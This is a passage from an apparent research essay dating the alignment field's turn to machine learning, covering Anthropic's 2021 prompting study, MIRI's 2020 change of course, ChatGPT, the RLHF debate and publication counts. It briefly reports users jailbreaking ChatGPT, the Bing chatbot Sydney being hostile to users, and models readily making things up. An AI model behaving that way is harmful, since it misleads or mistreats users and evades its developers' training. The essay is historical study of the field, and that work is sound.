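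The prompt improved the models' choices, especially those of the larger models. This was true even for questions about harm, although the assistant in the 14 conversations never refuses a dangerous request. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but adding it generally reduced toxicity in all but the smallest models. The prompt lowered small models' scores on coding tests but raised those of the two largest, so for them there was no "alignment tax" on this task. A researcher who had only small models would have wrongly concluded that the prompt makes models worse at coding, which supports the argument that alignment research needed large models.

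A long prompt takes up space that the user might need, so Askell and colleagues also trained models to act as though the prompt were always there. They trained a copy of the model, without the prompt, to match the probabilities that the original gave with it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would not have worked, because a model that sees the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list only learns that lists of numbers are common. The copy did about as well as the prompted original on many tests, though people preferred the original about 53% of the time.

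Another experiment ran into the difficulty Cotra had described. Contractors held conversations with pairs of models and chose between their replies about 6,000 times. The models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion weights and then hardly changed, although the largest model had four times as many. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two largest models were equally good. They suspected that the contractors, who had simple instructions and an incentive to work fast, could not tell the difference. If so, human judgement was already limiting what researchers could measure.

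They also compared two ways of training a model to rank answers. One model learned to imitate good answers, and the other learned from pairs of better and worse ones. Learning from pairs worked much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but made little difference when an answer was either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. To train on pairs, they used the same loss that Christiano and colleagues had used for simulated robots in 2017.

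These results are modest. The two people who wrote the prompt also helped write the 200 questions, and the models scored best on honesty even though they readily made things up in conversation. Askell and colleagues found the honesty result ironic. They did not claim to have aligned anything, but they showed that researchers could measure several kinds of alignment failure in one general system and see how each changed as the system grew.

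### MIRI changed course for other reasons

MIRI's main research push since 2017 ended seven months after GPT-3 appeared. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Despite the timing, the update mentions neither GPT-3 nor language models. Soares said that the work was going too slowly, given how hard alignment seemed and how soon human-level AI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise attributes the cutback to less concrete progress than expected.

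GPT-3 could have influenced Soares's sense of how soon human-level AI might arrive, but there are two reasons to doubt that it was decisive. First, MIRI had already reported disappointment with its concrete results in December 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Second, MIRI named language models when they did affect its plans. In its next strategy update, MIRI (2024) listed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, among the reasons for its 2023 move towards policy and public communication.

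MIRI's work on agent foundations continued alongside the failed project and did not end with the 2020 announcement. The failed project was an attempt to find a new way to build AI that people could align, without the gradual adjustment of weights that modern machine learning depends on. The agent-foundations work in 2020 included infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true description of the world may not be among the possibilities an agent can consider. According to MIRI, the agent-foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022.

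MIRI did not turn to language models either. It remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected its next projects to look unlike the popular ones, though one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, published a survey of 11 leading proposals for prosaic alignment that year. MIRI had spent three years looking for another way to build advanced AI and no longer expected to find one by that route, which left prosaic alignment with one fewer serious rival.

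### Plans older than GPT-3

The three texts of 2021 appeared within nineteen months of GPT-3, and all gave large language models as a reason to change what alignment researchers studied. But they came from a small circle of people. Eight of the Anthropic paper's 22 authors had also co-written the GPT-3 paper, and two, Amodei and Olah, had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Cotra said her idea was not original and credited people at OpenAI and DeepMind with similar thinking.

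Some of these people had expected something like GPT-3 for years. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei wrote a long, unpublished document in about 2018 arguing that known methods could achieve far more with more computing power. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar argument publicly in his essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research. Published evidence also supported this view. Brown and colleagues listed language models that had grown from 100 million weights to 17 billion in about two years, and cited work showing that prediction errors fell smoothly as models grew.

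*What just happened?* reports that Amodei justified scaling up GPT-2 and then GPT-3 partly by arguing that alignment research needed better models. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving recalled that his colleagues, after struggling to get language models to follow instructions, decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano apparently opposed this strategy inside the company. So at OpenAI, GPT-3 was partly a result of the turn to language models and cannot have been its original cause.

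GPT-3 had more effect on people who had heard the argument for scale and not accepted it. In 2019, Leike told DeepMind's safety team that human-level AI might be about six years away. *What just happened?* recalls that almost nobody at the company except Legg was sympathetic. Two years later, six DeepMind researchers put the progress of large language models first among their reasons for working on language. Irving's arrival partly explains this, but seeing a working model presumably persuaded people more than a forecast had.

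The evidence therefore supports 2020 as the date when the case for studying language models spread beyond OpenAI, but not as the date of the first change, from theory to machine learning. Most of the researchers in these texts who moved to language were already working on machine learning, and the largest group of theorists gave other reasons for changing its plans. Three texts also cannot show how many people followed their advice, and publication counts are better evidence of that. In March 2021 Cotra was still asking readers whether the work was a good idea, and Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to make it a priority.

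## What did ChatGPT change?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had each trained a language model from human feedback, so the release cannot mark the start of that work. The argument for dating the turn to machine learning from ChatGPT is that far more people, money and public attention came to alignment afterwards. On this view, the turn happened when the work became large rather than when a few teams took it up.

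### What OpenAI released

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods on slightly different data. OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with InstructGPT's data. As with InstructGPT, the next steps were ranking the model's responses and reinforcement learning, which OpenAI carried out over several rounds.

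ChatGPT's other ancestor was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before it answered. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only browser that the model used by writing commands, such as to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. The model then wrote an answer that cited the passages it had quoted. Labellers could check the answer against those passages instead of researching the question themselves, which made it easier to supervise a model on questions they knew little about.

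Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. People preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that WebGPT had convinced his team to make the next version conversational. People want to ask follow-up questions, and sometimes the model needs to ask what they meant. The team kept web browsing for a while but played it down, because GPT-3.5 already contained so much knowledge. A researcher from that period told Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote *What just happened?*, that the result was "WebGPT minus the Web". Nine of the WebGPT paper's 18 authors appear in ChatGPT's acknowledgements.

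The conversations were the main addition, and they helped the labellers as well as the users. Schulman told Patel that labellers had found InstructGPT's task confusing, because it is unclear what counts as completing a text helpfully, and that they had a much better sense of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user asks about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 1506 and then described what he might have thought.

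For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw ability on standard tests was not much different from that of earlier models, and Jan Leike said that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. Conversational data was an improvement, but a much smaller one than the move from game-playing agents to text, which OpenAI's researchers had made by 2019. ChatGPT's release in 2022 is therefore the weakest of the three candidates for when alignment methods turned to machine learning.

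### A hundred million testers

OpenAI did not expect much of the release. According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Discover's *The Year of the AI Conversation* repeats an estimate from the bank UBS that it had 100 million by the end of January 2023.

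Many of these users tried to make it misbehave. They found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do things it was trained to refuse, and the worst examples spread on social media. OpenAI responded with adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another and the second is trained on the attacks that succeed. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model's popularity had turned known problems into critical ones. She and Leike said the company had known about jailbreaks before the release. ChatGPT's users found few new kinds of failure, but they gave alignment researchers many more examples to study and gave the researchers' employers a commercial reason to fix the problems.

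Prominent scientists also began to speak publicly about the risks of AI. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about those risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The 2015 open letter had far more signatures, but it called for research to make AI robust and beneficial and did not mention extinction.

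Signing a statement takes little effort and does not change anyone's research. GPT-4, a much stronger model that OpenAI had released in March 2023, is also a possible cause. It had finished training in August 2022, according to Schulman, so the public would probably have been similarly surprised within months even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

### Promises, institutes and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over those four years. This would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company added capacity. If capacity doubled every year, for example, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of the total four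 years later.

OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received what OpenAI promised. The announcement shows that a leading company wanted to be seen treating alignment as important after ChatGPT, but it is poor evidence of how much research the company paid for. The team's plan also built on an older idea, found in the three proposals of 2018, of using AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones.

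Governments made more lasting commitments. In April 2023 the United Kingdom announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million of initial funding, and that November it turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models. The United States announced its own institute in the same week. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Before 2023 neither country had a public body whose main job was to test the most capable AI models for dangers of this kind.

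Private funding is harder to connect to the release. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the same month ChatGPT came out, and its collapse ended a charitable fund that had supported AI safety. But in December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in Superalignment grants, more than the Future of Life Institute had awarded in its entire 2015 programme. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, roughly six times what the entire field had spent in 2016.

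The newest headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, adds up estimates of the full-time staff at each organisation it lists as working on AI safety. It gives about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These numbers are rough, particularly for companies, which seldom publish the size of their safety teams.

Technical staff therefore doubled in three years, while the number of people in policy and other non-technical work grew fivefold. This suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had more effect on demand for AI policy than on technical research. The doubling, which is growth of about 26% a year, may even have been a slowdown. At that rate, the field would have needed about 75 technical researchers in 2016 to reach 300 by 2022. By AI Impacts' estimates, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had only about a dozen between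 them at the end of 2016. Unless some 60 others were working elsewhere, technical research grew faster before ChatGPT than after it. In absolute numbers, though, the three years after 2022 added as many technical researchers as all the years before.

### Did alignment research make ChatGPT possible?

Christiano (2023) defended his years of work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Some people in AI safety thought the work had done harm because it made AI more useful and profitable, which brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because a model that simply imitates good examples does nearly as well.

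In a baffled comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and gave RLHF at least half the credit.

Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was a much better model than GPT-3 to begin with. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI trained it to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He also thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

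Christiano's main evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* explains that the older one, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated samples of model output. The newer one, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and came out two days before ChatGPT. He had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. Commenters on his post reported different experiences. One had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. Commenters also pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 might differ in more than RLHF.

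Habryka's best evidence came a few weeks later, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. It called itself Sydney and was often hostile to users. It had apparently learned from chat transcripts without RLHF, so Habryka took it as a test of the next best method and judged the result commercially unviable. Ngo also cites Sydney in *What just happened?* and states as fact that it had no RLHF, whereas Habryka said he was relying on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not.

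The exchange produced the plausible compromise that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, tests on ordinary tasks would understate RLHF's value to a company whose users are trying to embarrass it.

Ngo's other evidence is that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. He describes that GPT-3 as already fine-tuned on demonstrations, but it was the plain model, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the imitation Christiano thought would be enough. Ouyang and colleagues also scored the models by comparing each with the fine-tuned GPT-3. Those scores support Ngo better, because models trained with reinforcement learning as well ranked above those trained only on demonstrations. Ngo reports the researcher Beth Barnes's objection that InstructGPT had probably adapted to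 the tastes of the labellers who judged it, but he does not think this changes much.

The dispute is partly about what counts as RLHF, since people can judge a model's outputs without any reinforcement learning. In the WebGPT experiments, Nakano and colleagues started with a model trained only to imitate people, then tried two ways of improving it with the same reward model, which was trained on human comparisons. When the model wrote 64 answers and they kept the one with the highest predicted rating, people preferred it to the original model's answer 68% of the time. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the figure was 58%. The human comparisons therefore helped even without reinforcement learning, but writing 64 answers to every question would probably be too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users.

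Schulman's account to Patel falls between the two positions. He doubted that one round of training on human-written examples would have been enough to make something like ChatGPT. He thought several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come "pretty close", but described that process as a bit more like reinforcement learning. So Christiano was probably right that OpenAI could have made something like ChatGPT without the reinforcement-learning step. It would have been much harder without people repeatedly correcting or comparing the model's answers, and alignment researchers had spent five years learning how to organise that work.

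They might still have been replaceable. Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF once it became profitable, and he named Schulman as someone who would have built ChatGPT or something equally good anyway. Habryka objected that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and Schulman had indeed co-written *Concrete Problems*. Habryka also said that the only company focused on more capable AI to have set up its own RLHF work was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. He overlooked DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, but Geoffrey Irving, who led its development, had also come from OpenAI's alignment work. Ngo argued more generally that if OpenAI had not built a chatbot first, other alignment researchers would have been the most likely to do so, and that they were telling themselves OpenAI would build one if they did not.

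The two sides ended up closer on the size of the effect. Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano then accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion. Christiano estimated that the release had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks more likely.

If Habryka and Ngo are right about RLHF, alignment researchers' turn to machine learning helped cause ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release in 2022 cannot have started that turn. If Christiano is right that RLHF made little difference, ChatGPT might have appeared without it, but the researchers who developed RLHF had still moved to language models years earlier. Christiano thought a stronger criticism than the one about RLHF was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models in the first place,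 which they were doing by 2020.

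## What do publication counts show?

Very few people ran alignment experiments in 2017 or tried to align language models in 2019, so their papers cannot show what the rest of the field was doing. Publication counts cover far more people. Several groups have collected papers on alignment or safety and sorted them by subject and year. They date the field's growth differently, from 2015 to 2024, mainly because they counted different things.

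### Forum posts and preprints

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used the two largest sources of alignment writing they could find. They took 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a moderated website for technical discussion, and 707 preprints, papers that researchers put online before peer review. The collection ended in March 2022.

A neural network trained on scientific papers turned each item's title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects received similar numbers. A procedure called k-means then sorted the items into five clusters. It starts with five points, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its items, and repeats this until the clusters stop changing. Kirchner and colleagues chose the number of clusters but did not specify their subjects in advance. They named the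 clusters afterwards, from the recurring words and the most prolific authors.

| Cluster | Items | Main subject | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Concepts and mathematics for thinking about alignment | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Human preferences and how to learn them | Stuart Armstrong (54) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
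| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act, usually trained by reinforcement learning | Sergey Levine (55) |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |

The clusters contain 3,201 items in total, somewhat more than Kirchner and colleagues list for the two collections. Alignment foundations is the largest cluster, with 31% of the items.

They also plotted each cluster's share over time, and judged from the chart that the field originated in alignment foundations, which led at the start before the other subjects gained ground. This order fits the funding figures for 2014. But they published the shares as a curve without yearly percentages, and the early part of the curve is based on few items, because each source had fewer than 20 a year around 2017. The chart therefore supports the order of events but gives no exact date.

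Including forum posts also makes theory look larger than it would in a count of papers alone. Theoretical work mostly appeared as forum posts and applied work as preprints. A post usually takes less effort than a paper, so a few people can write a great many. The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster have 444 credits between them, so they wrote up to 45% of it.

Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of preprints seemed to drop sharply after 2019. They suspected that the cause was their own collection, which extended a bibliography from 2020 and had missed many later papers. To find these, they trained a program to distinguish alignment papers from other AI papers that alignment researchers cite. It was only moderately accurate, scoring the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time when given one paper of each kind. They used it to add 4,621 preprints, and the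 drop disappeared. If none of the new papers belonged to the foundations cluster, that cluster's share would be 13% instead of 31%.

Kirchner and colleagues describe the foundations, value-alignment and governance clusters as theoretical. Together these make up 64% of the items. By that measure, theory was still in the majority in early 2022, after OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. But the 64% includes some prosaic theory, such as Christiano's posts in the value-alignment cluster.

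### Conference papers since 2020

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted only papers accepted by major conferences. Their main subject is how little safety research deals with racial harm, but they had to classify the whole literature to measure this. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 from their titles and abstracts. The papers came from four conferences on machine learning, three on language and three on ethics.

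The count uses a narrow definition of safety, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, misalignment, loss of control and catastrophe. One model picked out 3,172 possible safety papers, and a second model kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main aim.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
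| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold over these years. The conferences nearly tripled in size, but that accounts for only a small part of the growth, and safety papers' share of the total rose about 13-fold. As many safety papers appeared in 2023 as in the previous three years combined, and the steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024.

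Theorists published agent foundations papers at about the same rate from 2020 to 2025, but their share of safety papers fell because other people published so much more. Silva and Oduro report that the share fell from 17.6% in 2020 (6 of 34 papers) to 0.6% in 2025 (8 of 1,282). They found 37 such papers over the six years, which leaves 23 for the four years in between, or just under 6 a year. Their statement that agent foundations "almost disappeared" from safety research is therefore misleading, although their percentages are right.

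Theory did shrink as a share of accepted conference papers. Agent foundations fell from about one paper in 1,160 in 2020 to one in 2,520 in 2025. It did not grow with the rest of AI research, but the count shows no sign that theorists left.

These numbers are too small to support a much stronger conclusion. One extra theory paper in 2020 would have changed the share by about three percentage points, and Silva and Oduro mark that year's shares as unstable. Agent-foundations work had also always appeared mostly outside machine learning conferences. The foundations cluster contains 988 items, compared with the six conference papers of 2020, though the cluster covers many years and a wider range of topics.

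The count can't show when the field moved from theory-first research to machine learning, because theory was already a small minority at the start of the count. In 2020, 19 of the 34 safety papers were about interpretability and related attempts to understand what models do. Silva and Oduro do record a later shift toward attacking, defending, restricting and testing models, which rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%. This work includes red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its failures, and training models to behave as intended. They link its growth to the release of chatbots.

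To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from another company repeat samples of the work. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. They matched 85% of the time on whether that concern was a main aim, but chance would produce much of this agreement because most papers passed. When the labels differed, one of the researchers checked the paper and usually sided with the original label. The yearly totals are therefore somewhat uncertain, though errors of this kind could hardly produce a 38-fold rise. A larger limitation is that the count leaves out preprints, journals, workshops and company reports, where a lot of alignment research appears.

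### Language models in AI research as a whole

Like safety research, AI research as a whole shifted toward language models after 2022. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers of every kind at five major conferences between 2017 and 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

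The number of reinforcement learning papers grew more evenly, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. The conferences grew at nearly the same rate, from 2,445 papers to 19,800, so reinforcement learning's share hardly changed, going from 5.6% to 6.1%. The share of papers on language models rose from less than 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025.

Khanbayov and Kurban call a sudden rise like this a phase transition, by analogy with physics. Their rule is that a topic "explodes" if its yearly count at some point in 2023–2025 is at least three times its count in 2022. They fixed the rule before scoring any topics so that they could not adjust it to suit a favourite. Of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, 30 passed. Language models passed easily, with more than ten times as many papers. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, more than ten times the total for 2021 and 2022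 combined, so safety would pass too.

Khanbayov and Kurban's relative threshold depends on how fast the whole field is growing, although they say it avoids this. The five conferences published 2.27 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that only kept its share would reach 2.27 times its earlier count. A topic would pass the test if its share rose by a third, which is too modest an increase to call an explosion. Language models would pass a much stricter test.

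The rule also can't detect a transition before 2023, because it compares everything with 2022. It would not have detected a tripling of papers on experimental alignment between 2015 and 2017. To look for a break in any year, a researcher could fit one smooth trend to the whole series, then fit two trends that meet at a possible break, and check whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain. Khanbayov and Kurban describe no such test. They base their claim that reinforcement learning grew smoothly on its rise in every year and the shape of its curve.

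They tested whether an explosion can be predicted. They looked for topics that were new, had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, had appeared at three or more of the conferences, and had between 5 and 300 papers a year. In 2022, 71 topics met these conditions, and 19 of them (27%) later exploded, twice the rate for all topics. The method missed 11 explosions, including interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to count as new. Interpretability is also the largest subject among Silva and Oduro's safety papers, so one of the biggest recent changes in safety research was rapid growth in an established topic.

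Part of the growth may be a change in keywords, since a paper that trained a language model to summarise might once have listed only "summarisation". The subject of papers listed under the same keyword can also change. Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that RLHF and similar work on language models contributed to the recent growth in reinforcement learning. If so, papers under that heading moved partly from game-playing agents to text while the count rose smoothly.

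Publication counts rose steeply in 2023, four years after OpenAI's first experiments on aligning language models, so OpenAI's alignment team turned to language models before most AI researchers did. There was no comparable rise in the two years after GPT-3's release.

### Broader definitions and earlier dates

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, define safety much more broadly and find growth from 2016. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works. They read the resulting 2,783 candidates and kept 383.

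Many of the papers they found are about safe reinforcement learning, including the safe-exploration problem from *Concrete Problems*. Others dealt with classifiers that make mistakes on unusual data, or with inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a network. The most common risk was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, the category that includes Soares and colleagues' work on corrigibility.

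Most researchers in this literature had never done theory-first research, so there was no general turn from it to machine learning. About 10% of the papers presented algorithms with proofs, often without experiments, but the proofs were typically about things like the size of a learning system's errors. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see the field as an extension of ordinary safety engineering and suggest that the spread of deep learning partly explains its growth.

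Two other reviews give slightly earlier dates. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for work up to 2019, including AI ethics and policy, and found a significant increase from 2015, mostly in interpretability. They found little work on reward hacking or safely interrupting an agent, which were among the first subjects of alignment experiments. "Fuzzy systems", an older approach to AI, was a keyword of 929 papers, so the search evidently included many researchers outside the *Concrete Problems* group.

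*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment published up to November 2023. It found that publication began in earnest around 2015. It also separated papers that argue for a way of thinking about the problem from papers that develop a technique, and found no clear trend in the balance between them. Of these reviews, it comes closest to testing whether theory gave way to practice. But its theory category includes arguments about ethics and human values, so agent foundations could have declined without affecting the balance.

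Growth in safety publications from 2015 or 2016 is weak evidence of a turn, because all AI research was growing. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that publication sped up after 2015 in all five subfields it examined. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A safety literature that grew tenfold over that decade would only have kept pace with these conferences. The reviews by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, Juric and colleagues, and McKinlay and colleagues count safety or value-alignment papers without dividing by the total number of AI papers, so their counts don't distinguish growing interest in safety from the growth of AI research.

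| Study | What they counted | Years covered | When they see growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Safety, ethics and policy, broadly defined | 1985–2019 | From 2015 |
| McKinlay and colleagues | Papers on value alignment | To November 2023 | From about 2015 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Safety, including robustness and control | To November 2023 | From 2016 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment posts and preprints | To March 2022 | From 2017 |
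| Khanbayov and Kurban | Language-model papers of every kind | 2017–2025 | From 2023 |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety of highly capable AI | 2020–2025 | Steepest from 2023 to 2024 |

Silva and Oduro measured how much the definition of safety affects the count. Another 2026 study, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, had applied a broad definition to many of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro reclassified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and put only 27% under safety, 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics. Some of the papers they moved to general machine learning were about cautious forms of reinforcement learning. A definition that excludes such work understates how much safety research was done in the deep RL years.

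The narrow definition also classes an attack on a language model as safety but an attack on an ordinary image classifier as reliability. If a researcher switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models after 2022, their papers would start to count as safety even if their methods and motives stayed the same. Such switches can explain only part of the rise, because attacks and defences make up about a quarter of the safety papers counted.

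### Venue, delay and the first year of a count

Whether the field seems to be growing can depend on where researchers look for papers. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They included a paper only if they thought its authors would probably not have written it without that concern. The database covers 2016 to 2020 most thoroughly, a period that includes the earliest candidate date and the year GPT-3 came out.

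| Technical safety research counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from organisations focused on safety | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| The same, plus blog posts and other web pages | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall in formal papers. The pandemic might have delayed research, researchers might have moved to blog posts, or the newest papers might not yet have reached the lists the database drew on. Riedel and Deibel warned against strong conclusions and added that their coverage of blog posts was haphazard. Still, alignment research appears to have shrunk in the year GPT-3 appeared if one uses only the first row, but to have grown if one uses only the last.

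Publication delays make changes in research look later than they were. Authors usually submit papers to a large AI conference about six months before it, after months of work. Many of the papers that Silva and Oduro count under 2024 therefore describe research from 2023. With this delay taken into account, the steepest rise in their counts falls in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release and the year GPT-4 came out.

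The delay can be much longer for theory. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance, but change the date when a journal publishes it. Their example is "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares that was available by 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2020. The database therefore places this agent-foundations paper in the year of GPT-3 rather than the year of the preferences paper. Philosophy journals are generally slower than machine-learning conferences, so counts by publication date tend to make theory look more recent than experiments done at the same time.

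A count also can't show a change that happened before its first year, and coverage of that year is often poor. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, analysed more than 100,000 papers from 2020 to 2025. They report that work on aligning models with human preferences passed 200 papers a year by 2025, and that safety and robustness grew the most steeply of any topics. But from a group of five machine-learning conferences, their collection has only 264 papers for 2020 and 4,703 for 2021. Three of those conferences accepted 3,669 papers in 2020, by Silva and Oduro's count. A topic that kept a constant share of the collection's papers from these five conferences would appear to grow almost 18-fold between 2020 and 2021.

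Silva and Oduro cover 2020 much better, but their data start that year, so the low figure for 2020 makes the field look almost new. The experiments on gridworlds and human preferences were already three years old by then. Their data are good evidence that safety research at these conferences grew enormously after 2022, but they can't be evidence against an earlier turn because they include nothing from 2016 or 2017.

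### What would test 2016 and 2017

A proper test would have to start by about 2012, to establish a baseline before MIRI's 2014 agenda and *Concrete Problems*. It would need to include preprints, technical reports and forum posts as well as conference papers, because MIRI published mainly in the first three. It should count each type separately, so that a hundred short posts do not outweigh ten long papers, and date each item by its first public appearance.

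Researchers would also have to label each item by kind of work (theory-first, theory about machine learning, or experiment) and by material (such as RL agents, language models or none). Riedel and Deibel's database is the best place to begin, since it covers 2016 and 2017 and selects papers by their motive. But it groups agent foundations with work on neural networks under "technical safety", and its coverage before 2016 is incomplete. Silva and Oduro's method could supply the missing labels with little effort. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* covers conference papers going back to 2014, so those papers could provide the total for comparison.

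If the whole field turned to machine learning in 2016 and 2017, the share of experimental work should rise sharply between 2015 and 2018, even after excluding papers by OpenAI and DeepMind. If the rise disappears without those two companies, the early date applies only to their teams. If experiments did not become the majority until after 2022, the early work was a forerunner of the turn. Small yearly counts would make the shares less reliable. If a year had only 40 papers and the underlying share of experiments was 50%, chance alone could put the observed share anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

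The data should also follow individual authors, because yearly totals don't show who wrote the papers. The same few people could have written the six agent-foundations papers of 2020 and the eight of 2025, or newcomers could have replaced theorists who now work on language models.

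## When do the researchers who were there say it happened?

Several people who worked on alignment at the time have written down when they think the turn happened. They can explain why people changed direction and describe changes of mind that produced no papers, neither of which can be learned from publication counts. Most of them also have strong opinions on whether the turn was a good thing, which may affect the dates they give.

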